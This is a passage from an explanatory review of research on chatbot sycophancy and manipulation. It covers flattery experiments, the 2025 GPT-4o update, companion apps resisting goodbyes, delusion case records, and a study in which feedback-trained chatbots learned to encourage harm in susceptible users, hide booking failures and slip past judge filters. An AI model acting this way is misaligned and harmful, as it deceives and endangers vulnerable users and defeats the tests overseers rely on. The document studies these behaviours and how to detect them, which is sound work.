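| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) |
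| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" source (801 people) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel (800 people) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, where people had their own memories to weigh against the chatbot's opinion. The live chat's effect sizes, estimated from the intervals, were roughly d = 0.6 for feeling in the right and d = 0.26 for willingness to make amends. That willingness fell by about 10%, so the average participant would still be slightly more willing than unwilling.

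The researchers measured these effects straight after a single conversation, as part of a survey that took about 20 minutes. They did not check whether anyone later apologised or still felt the same way the next day. In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the other person didn't exist and apologising had no real consequences.

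### Whether flattery reduced concern

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral group, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. A neutral reply is hard to write, because participants often took such replies as quiet approval. In the live chat, the critical version was as one-sided as the flattering one, since it was instructed to condemn whatever the participant had done.

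It is harder to tell whether the flattered participants had become worse at judging their quarrels when the quarrels were real. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit readers had blamed the writer, so participants' greater confidence that they were right was probably a mistake. The real quarrels were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody heard the other side. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and some who agreed to change may have been criticised unfairly.

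People also apologise less when they think they did nothing wrong, even if they care about the other person as much as before. The man who shouted at his sister might refuse to apologise and still drive her to hospital that evening. The experiments can't separate a change in participants' opinion of the quarrel from a change in their concern for the other person. One result suggests that their attention might shift away from that person, since the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than the critical replies did. To measure concern more directly, researchers could give participants a chance to do the other person a favour unrelated to the quarrel.

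Participants didn't seem to notice the slant. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as those who talked to the critical one. People who saw their chatbot as more objective were more strongly affected by flattery.

Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Changing the reply's tone had no reliable effect on their judgements either, so a company couldn't prevent a flattering chatbot from influencing people by making it sound less friendly.

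Participants also rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A company that relies on satisfaction ratings could therefore end up with a chatbot that gives worse advice, which is roughly what OpenAI reported after an update in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

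Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

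The update combined several changes, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked helpful separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

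OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automatic tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, which fits the results of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

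OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also said it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

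This is unusually good evidence that covert influence can arise in a deployed product without anyone intending it, because the company itself described the cause. But its account doesn't establish how many people were affected or what they did as a result. Users noticed the change because it was sudden and extreme. If it had happened gradually over a year, fewer people would probably have noticed, since they would have had no recent version to compare it with.

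Restoring the old version didn't eliminate sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the faulty update. In the four quarrels in their study, that version defended the people whom Reddit readers had blamed.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Flattery may keep people coming back, but some companion apps also try to stop them from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

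In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell from the user, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. By saying goodbye, a user signals that they are about to leave while the chatbot can still reply.

The researchers then tested six popular apps: Replika, Character.ai, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the companions' replies used one of six emotional tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new selfie. A few companions wrote as if physically holding the user back.

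The study tested real apps, but a program sent the goodbyes after a very short chat, so the 37% figure might be different for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. The study also recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't establish why they wrote it. A company could have asked for these replies, or a model could have picked them up from human conversations and kept using them because they held people's attention.

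De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. The most effective ones increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That is the largest effect, not the average, and it can still mean only a few more messages because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. An annoyed user who sends three messages explaining why they have to go would look highly engaged in the app's statistics.

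In the final experiment, these tactics made people more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative and to say they would stop using it, especially when its language was needy or controlling. A hint about a secret drew less of this reaction and could be harder to recognise as pressure, because users may think they stayed out of ordinary curiosity. A company has a reason to keep the tactics that users don't resent, even if these delay users from leaving just as long as the others.

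*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on social chatbots, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from a company's incentives. The farewell messages are an observed risk, at least in these apps. The idea that such messages make users dependent over months is still an inference, because the experiments tested only short conversations.

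### Four weeks with ChatGPT

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type to ChatGPT, to speak with a version that had a neutral voice or to speak with one that had a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

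By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely than at the start, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Every participant used it, so the study had no comparison group, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The study gives better evidence on how different kinds of chatbot compare. People who talked to the chatbot by voice ended up a little less lonely than people who typed, by 0.04 points with the neutral voice and 0.03 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 4. These differences are tiny compared with the standard deviation of participants' starting scores, which was 0.77. Voice users also scored lower on emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot. Their scores were 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11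 lower with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier (0.03 points) but slightly less dependent (0.06 points) than those who could discuss anything.

Even these comparisons are not purely randomised effects, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people used ChatGPT, which the type of chatbot affected. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the expressive one. If an expressive voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, then comparing people who talked for the same length of time would leave out this part of the voice's effect and make the voice look safer than it was. The difference in time is more straightforward, since the researchers assigned the voices at random.

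The study's most worrying finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, depended on the chatbot more and had more trouble controlling their use. This is only a correlation, because the researchers accounted for each person's scores at the start but did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. Heavy use could also have made people lonelier by taking up their evenings. Both could have happened, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

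Few participants were heavy users by ordinary standards. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, and the highest was less than 28 minutes. Most participants had never used a companion app. Those who had were more dependent on ChatGPT by the end of the study, possibly because they already had the habit.

A more human-sounding chatbot did not necessarily create more attachment. People shared more about themselves by text than by voice, and the text version replied with more empathy and more often reminded people of the value of human contact. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private, or that it lets people imagine whatever voice they like. Automatic analysis suggested that the expressive voice version ignored the user's boundaries in 14.2% of its messages, compared with 3.2% for text, though part of the difference may come from the voice system interrupting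 people before they finished.

The study offers little evidence that a few minutes a day with ChatGPT harms the average adult. It can't rule out harm to a small number of people who use the chatbot for hours, and most reports of delusions involve these heavy users.

### Delusions in long conversations

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Since 2025, journalists have reported on people who came to believe, over long conversations with a chatbot, that they had made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, dependency and suicide.

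Moore and colleagues obtained chat records from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The records contained 391,562 messages, though such records often leave out part of a person's history with chatbots. Among conversations where the researchers could identify the model, most were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label every message and checked a sample themselves.

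All 19 people treated the chatbot as conscious at some point and expressed friendly or romantic affection for it. About half discussed a supposed scientific breakthrough, such as travelling faster than light. The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. They often restated the user's idea, praised it and made it sound more important than the user had claimed. In 21.2% of their messages, they implied that they had feelings or consciousness.

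Affection and claims of consciousness tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was conscious. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot. The romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic in conversations they already wanted to continue.

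The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide. The results for threats against other people are less clear. Most of the paper says the chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, but one passage gives 17%, which is also the paper's figure for how often they discouraged it, so that passage may contain a mix-up.

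The language model's labels are also imperfect. They matched the researchers' majority opinion on 77.9% of the messages the researchers checked, and agreement was very poor for some categories, including whether the chatbot had exaggerated its abilities. The researchers themselves reviewed every message labelled as suicidal or violent, so the count of suicidal messages is more reliable than most of the other counts.

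The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out records that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 cases involved delusions and these percentages don't describe ordinary chatbot users. The records can show what such conversations look like, but not how common they are. They also can't show that sycophancy sets these cases apart, because the researchers did not analyse a similar set of long conversations that ended well.

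A rate of harm requires the number of people affected and the number exposed. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large collection of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This confirms that clinicians see such cases outside support groups. The count could be too low, because psychiatrists don't always ask about chatbots and patients don't always mention them. It could also be too high, because a note that a patient used a chatbot doesn't establish that the chatbot did harm. The surveys of chatbot use show that a very large number of people could be exposed, so even a rare problem could affect many of them.

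### Whether chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse

Moore and colleagues avoid the popular term "AI psychosis" because psychosis is broader than delusion and can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Their records rarely include a diagnosis, so some participants may have been ill before they started using a chatbot, some may have become ill later, and some may have held a strange belief without having a psychotic illness.

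One view is that chatbots mostly worsen an existing vulnerability to delusions. Mild delusional experiences occur in the general population, and they are more likely to become serious when something reinforces them, such as isolation. On this view, a sycophantic chatbot reinforces them by agreeing with a strange idea and developing it further at any hour, and by replacing the friends and relatives who would usually question it.

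In 1919, long before computers, people with schizophrenia were describing an "influencing machine" that they believed controlled them through invisible wires. People often build delusions from the technology around them, so a delusion about AI isn't necessarily caused by AI. Without ChatGPT, someone with a delusion about it might have become ill at the same time and had a delusion about satellites instead.

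But besides supplying a theme, the chatbots in these records answered, agreed and added details. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a conscious version of one of the characters. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood could draw a person in regardless of what the chatbot is agreeing with. Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which sycophancy produced delusional spirals even in an ideally rational reasoner. If that applied to people, they could develop delusional spirals without prior illness. However, the result shows only that this could happen in principle, because a simulated reasoner has no friends to ask and doesn't sleep.

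In experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected a broad range of people, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But nobody has shown that becoming surer you were right to exclude a colleague from a party leads to something as extreme as believing you have unlocked a conscious machine.

Current evidence supports the view that chatbots worsen existing problems better than the view that they commonly make healthy people psychotic, mainly because there is so little evidence for the second. This is little reassurance, since turning a manageable illness into a crisis is still serious harm, and people often don't know they are vulnerable until they first become ill.

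The order of events would help separate these explanations. Researchers could assess people's symptoms, sleep and isolation before they begin using a chatbot heavily, then every few weeks afterwards, and compare them with similar people who use it little. If strange beliefs usually appeared before heavy use, illness would be drawing people to chatbots. The case that chatbots can cause delusions would be much stronger if heavy use came first in people with no earlier symptoms. Researchers would have to step in when a participant became unwell, so they would learn less about how such cases end.

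## A simulated therapy chatbot trained on user approval

Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote to someone who came to harm, but they rarely show how it learned to write that. To study this, researchers need to control the training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win the approval of simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate users without being told to, and in one experiment they manipulated almost only the users who rewarded it. The paper was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

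### One round of training

The main experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In the therapy setting, a round of training went as follows:

1. The chatbot received notes about an invented patient, including their job, history and character traits, and a message from the patient. Another language model had written thousands of these cases in advance.
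2. The chatbot replied.
3. A second copy of Llama played the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The score was an average, Σ *k* · *p*(*k*), where *p*(*k*) is the probability that this model gave to the rating *k*.
4. A program ranked the conversations by score. It marked the top sixteenth with a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth with a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
5. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the approved ones more probable and replies like the disapproved ones less probable.

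The updated chatbot then met new patients, and the rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers set the simulated patients' preferences. In the overspending cases, they told the rating model that a susceptible patient "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and that other patients wanted to be told not to. The experiment therefore assumes that some people reward harmful encouragement, and tests what happens when a chatbot is trained on their ratings.

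### Why it pays to single out a few users

In an invented example, 1,000 people use a therapy chatbot and 20 of them (2%) are susceptible. Those 20 rate a careful reply 4 and an encouraging one 9, while the other 980 rate a careful reply 8 and an encouraging one 2. Training on these ratings can favour a chatbot that harms only the susceptible few, by giving them encouraging replies and everyone else careful ones.

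| How the chatbot replies | Average rating | People who get harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully to everyone | 7.92 | 0 |
| Encouragingly to everyone | 2.14 | 1,000 |
| Encouragingly only to the susceptible 20 | 8.02 | 20 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, but the thumbs ratings put more pressure on the chatbot than this suggests. If it starts by replying carefully to everyone, about 62 conversations get a thumbs-down, including all 20 with susceptible users, so 2% of users give almost a third of the thumbs-downs. If the chatbot then happens to encourage one of these users, that reply scores 9, higher than any careful reply, and gets a thumbs-up.

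The chatbot also needs some way to tell users apart. If *p* is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, an encouraging reply earns 2 + 7*p* on average and a careful one earns 8 − 4*p*. Encouragement earns more only when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. A clue in the user's notes or messages therefore has to raise the probability from 2% to above that threshold. Repeated training can push the chatbot's replies in the same direction without the chatbot doing this calculation.

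### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket or table | Hearing nothing about errors, although the booking tool always failed | Claim success, change the subject or discourage the booking |
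| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Play down the dangers, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

In these first experiments, every user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy case, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot praised the plan and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings".

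The researchers then made only some of the therapy patients susceptible. Even when only 2% were, the chatbot learned to encourage those patients' harmful wishes while replying appropriately to almost everyone else. This was the lowest share they reported, so the problem could also occur below 2%. Their online summary, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argues that the number of susceptible users in the training data probably matters more than their share. If so, a popular product could have enough susceptible users for a chatbot to learn this behavior even if they were very rare.

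In the clearest example, a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible patients received the same message from two versions of "Pedro", who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he was exhausted. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, and suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress. Each Pedro would have seen only his own reply, so neither could have noticed the difference.

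In a follow-up where half the patients were susceptible, the notes called no one gullible, and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for susceptible patients and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than when the notes said "gullible", perhaps because that word had made it more cautious. In another version, the two groups had identical opening messages and no notes, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. Its targeting was poor, which exposed more people to harm. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible patients and 20% of those with the others.

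### Whether the chatbot meant to manipulate

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the patient, even when the notes ruled that out. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting a patient's weakness.

Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is uncertain evidence of intent. The researchers had also used a prompt they call "very extreme", which repeatedly asked for the deeper motive behind each goal and so invited dramatic answers. Whether or not the chatbot had anything like a plan, ratings rewarded replies that exploited certain people, and training made those replies more common.

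### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether a hint about what the user believes changes the chatbot's answers to quiz questions. The other measures whether the chatbot's feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution is more positive when the user claims to like it. The toxicity test scores the chatbot's sentence completions for offensive language.

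Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of the therapy patients were susceptible, the scores didn't change. This makes sense because quiz questions don't include notes about a dependent patient, and a chatbot can encourage someone to gamble politely. More recently, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reported direct tests of manipulation with human participants, covering health, finance and public policy.

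### Remedies that helped, failed or backfired

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harm only slightly in some settings, and did little for the therapy chatbot even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the therapy chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

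The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and exclude harmful ones from the good examples. The researchers tried a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, most clearly in therapy, but no version worked best in every setting.

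In the therapy simulation, the judge filtered out most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers attribute this to the mild cases that remained. For example, if a slightly indulgent reply to a gambler passes the filter and gets a better rating than a firm one, training favours indulgence, and the chatbot can become more indulgent than any example it was trained on. If this explanation is right, developers have to remove unacceptable replies and also check which behaviour the ratings favour among the acceptable ones.

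Filtering backfired in the booking setting. The judge had access to the booking failure and was instructed to treat hiding an error as deceptive. The chatbot stopped claiming success but began talking users out of booking. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot warned that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. This is harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, which they would discover on arrival, because someone who stays home may never learn that the booking system was down.

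The judge might be more useful for checking replies before users see them, at least in therapy, where it recognised most of the harmful ones. It would help less with the booking chatbot's gentle discouragement.

Another option is to train on ratings from paid reviewers. The chatbot usually knows nothing about them, so it can't tailor its replies to one reviewer's weaknesses, though it can still exploit weaknesses that reviewers share, such as not being able to see a failed booking. Deleting personal notes from a user's file would probably protect less, since the chatbot could also pick out susceptible users from what they wrote. Someone at Carroll's talk suggested identifying susceptible users and leaving their ratings out of training, which the experiments didn't test. Carroll said he would need to think about it more.

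### How far the result applies to real products

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness. Real people don't get their preferences from a one-line instruction, and many would be horrified if a therapist praised their plan to steal. Williams and colleagues accept that their users don't represent the general population, and argue only that a small minority of real users might give similar ratings. They also concede that some settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools sometimes work and risky choices don't reliably end well.

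The chatbots were also small by today's standards. The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about three times as many as the Llama model. A different training method also gave similar results. A much larger model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but it might also have stronger safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in current products. It also doesn't cover long relationships, because most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harm didn't clearly increase.

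Ratings are also much scarcer in reality than in the simulation, which marked one conversation in eight with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. But Meta has so many users that the team could still collect about 100,000 hearts for training. If 2% of those came from susceptible people, that would be 2,000 examples.

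Han and colleagues provide the closest test with real users. They trained a model to predict which replies users would give a heart, then used its predictions, along with helpfulness and safety, as rewards for training a chatbot. In a live comparison, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. It also became more "positive and bubbly", and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When hearts had too much influence in training, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often give a heart when they say goodbye.

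This confirms that training on approval from real users can make a chatbot seek approval and become somewhat less safe. However, a gushing farewell is much less serious than encouraging drug use, and the team did not report whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. The heart predictor tended to give low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues relied mainly on the separate safety reward to correct this, which may not be enough if the harm is too subtle for that reward to detect.

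*Who's in Charge?* (2026) supports the assumption that people sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. In real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, users gave more thumbs-ups than usual where the researchers flagged a moderate or severe risk of disempowering the user. This doesn't show that training on those ratings would produce a manipulative chatbot, and some users may want to hand over a decision. But a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes favoured the riskier ones, so replacing users' ratings with a model's judgement might not solve the problem.

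Companies train on ratings like these, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed. OpenAI still calls the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has also seen stored user memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that they do so broadly. The simulated chatbot used its notes about patients in a more extreme way.

In a more recent paper, Meta is more cautious about individual ratings but still aims for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger up to April 2025. The main reward came from trained reviewers, who compared how engaging replies were. The team tried predicting several user reactions but used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user kept talking, to help select example replies for training. The paper calls the effective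 use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

User behaviour still helped decide whether each new version counted as an improvement. Meta compared versions in week-long tests, and the best result was a 19.4% rise in active users' engagement. One version scored unusually well with the reward model but did slightly worse on this measure with real users, so the team set a limit on how high that score should go. The limit guards against low engagement, but it would not stop a chatbot from keeping a lonely user talking by agreeing with everything they say.

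No known study has shown a commercial chatbot learning to single out susceptible users in this way. Repeating the full experiment on real patients would be unethical, but a developer could run a safer version of the Pedro comparison with pairs of invented users who differ in a single trait. It could write a careful and a harmful reply for each pair, then check whether its reward model scores the harmful reply higher for one user but not the other. If so, the incentive exists before anyone has used the chatbot.

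## How hidden influence is detected

Asking people whether a system influenced them can miss its effects, because the people it affects are often the ones who did not notice. In one of the voice experiments, making participants' own voices sound happier raised their ratings only if they had not noticed the change. A survey would have collected complaints mainly from people the voice had not swayed. Telling users to watch for influence may not help either, since warnings about slanted writing suggestions failed.

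Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the chatbot, and fewer than average to those in which they seemed to have acted against their own values on its advice. The researchers often identified the second kind of conversation by the user's regret, so low ratings are expected there, whereas users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to regret the conversation.

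### A randomised test

A better test compares people who have a feature with similar people who don't:

1. Choose the outcome and write down how to analyse it.
2. Measure the outcome in everyone.
3. Assign the feature at random.
4. Measure the outcome again and compare the change in the two groups.
5. Only then ask participants what they noticed, starting with open questions.

The awareness questions come last because they reveal the study's purpose. Someone who has just answered "Did the app discourage you from seeing a doctor?" will think about doctors differently when answering the next question.

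Suppose a company wants to know whether a more reassuring tone makes users of its health chatbot less willing to see a doctor. It randomly assigns 400 users to the new tone and 400 to the old one for a month. Before and after, everyone rates from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to see a doctor about a worrying symptom. The standard deviation is 20 points, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

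| | New tone | Old tone |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 62 | 62 |
| Average after | 59 | 63 |
| Change | −3 | +1 |
| Said the chatbot had steered them | 15% | 12% |

The new tone lowered willingness by 4 points compared with the old one (d = 0.2). Measuring only the people who got the new tone would have shown a drop of 3 points, because it would have missed the slight rise among people who got the old tone.

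The awareness rate also needs a comparison group. Of the people who got the new tone, 15% said the chatbot had steered them, but so did 12% of those who got the old tone. Most of the 15% may therefore have been guessing, or complaining about something both versions did.

The company should report the shift and the awareness rate separately, because a single combined score would hide cases where people notice the steering and follow it anyway. It should also keep the people who noticed in the analysis. Dropping them to isolate a "covert" effect would remove the more observant people from only one group, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

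Even a well-run test finds only changes in what it measures. This one would miss a chatbot that left people just as willing to see a doctor but less willing to confide in their families, or one whose effect took a year to appear.

### How many people a test needs

Small effects are easy to miss because people's answers vary for all sorts of other reasons. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

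*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. The 1.96 sets the bar high enough that chance alone would clear it only 5% of the time, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for a real effect to clear it 80% of the time. The 2 is there because both groups contribute random variation.

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5 requires about 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 requires about 393, so the invented chatbot trial was only just large enough. In earlier experiments, several effects on opinions and on willingness to make amends were close to 0.2.

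If a communication aid has only 40 users, with 20 in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.89 standard deviations, a very large change. It would detect an effect of 0.2 about one time in ten. Even then, the result would overstate the effect, because a difference in a group this small must exceed about 0.62 to count as significant, which is three times the true effect. If a manufacturer ran this trial and reported "no significant influence", that would be weak evidence that the aid has no influence.

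Measuring people beforehand reduces the number of people needed if their earlier scores predict their later ones. When the two scores have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first multiplies that number by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, the 393 falls to about 200, so a trial with 20 people per group would still be far too small.

### Switching a feature on and off

With few users, it is usually better to compare each person with themselves. The researchers switch the feature on for some periods and off for others, in random order, so lasting differences between people no longer blur the result. If each person has *k* periods of each kind, the total number of people needed is about

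*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − *r*) / (*k* × *d*²)

where *r* is now the correlation between one person's scores in different periods. The table shows what 40 users could achieve if *r* is 0.7.

| Design | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 20 people with the feature, 20 without | 0.89 |
| All 40 people, one period on and one off | 0.34 |
| All 40 people, three periods on and three off | 0.20 |

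With one-week periods, the last design takes six weeks. The calculation assumes that everyone responds to the feature in roughly the same way and that one unusual week doesn't affect the next. People can keep their devices during the "off" periods. A communication aid, for example, could keep working but rank its suggestions neutrally.

Researchers can also use the design to study one person, which matters when a device is rare or its settings are individual. Detecting a change of one standard deviation in a single user would take about seven pairs of periods. Detecting a change of 0.2 standard deviations would take well over a hundred, so this method is unlikely to find subtle effects.

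The main threat is carry-over, in which an effect persists after the feature is turned off. If half of an effect of 0.2 persists, the difference between on and off periods is only 0.1, and the trial needs four times as many people. If all of it persists, the difference disappears and the feature looks harmless. This is a realistic worry because people kept making a simulated AI's mistakes after it was removed, and the difference in opioid prescribing continued after the sponsored pain alert ended.

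Researchers can leave a gap between periods or discard the first few days of each, but they have to guess how long the effect lasts. They can also start with a long off period and check whether later off periods differ from it. If carry-over is severe, the cleanest remaining comparison is between people who started with the feature on and those who started with it off, which brings the trial back to two groups of 20.

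On-off testing therefore works well for influence that fades quickly, such as a change in mood that depends on the current being delivered at that moment, but poorly for learned habits. Repeated switching also makes a feature easier to notice, which could weaken the effect being tested.

### Influence that an average hides

A feature can have no visible effect on average and still do serious harm. Suppose a chatbot feature shifts 2% of users by 0.8 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest. The average shift is 0.016 standard deviations, and detecting it would take roughly 61,000 people per group.

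If researchers can identify susceptible people in advance, they need only about 25 of them per group. To find that many, they would have to recruit around 1,250 people per group, which is still far easier than testing without knowing who is susceptible. But the susceptible group may not match any category on a questionnaire. A company that compares results for 20 traits should expect about one false alarm by chance, so it would have to confirm any finding with new people.

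Effects can also cancel out across users. If adaptive software raises anxiety in half of its users and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average won't change, and the only sign may be a slightly wider spread of scores. Switching the software on and off repeatedly for each person can reveal this because it gives an estimate of the effect on that person. Comparing replies to two invented users, like the two versions of Pedro, needs no volunteers and can catch tailored behaviour that standard tests miss. However, this comparison shows only how the software's output differs, and only for the traits that testers thought to vary.

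### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest randomised studies of manipulation by a chatbot come from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement.

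Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some turned over cards that mostly favoured one option. Others chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to deceive them. The rest chatted with a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

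In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One sleep tablet, for instance, worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and gentler. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many of the people who first preferred one supplement switched to the other when the cards or chatbot promoted it.

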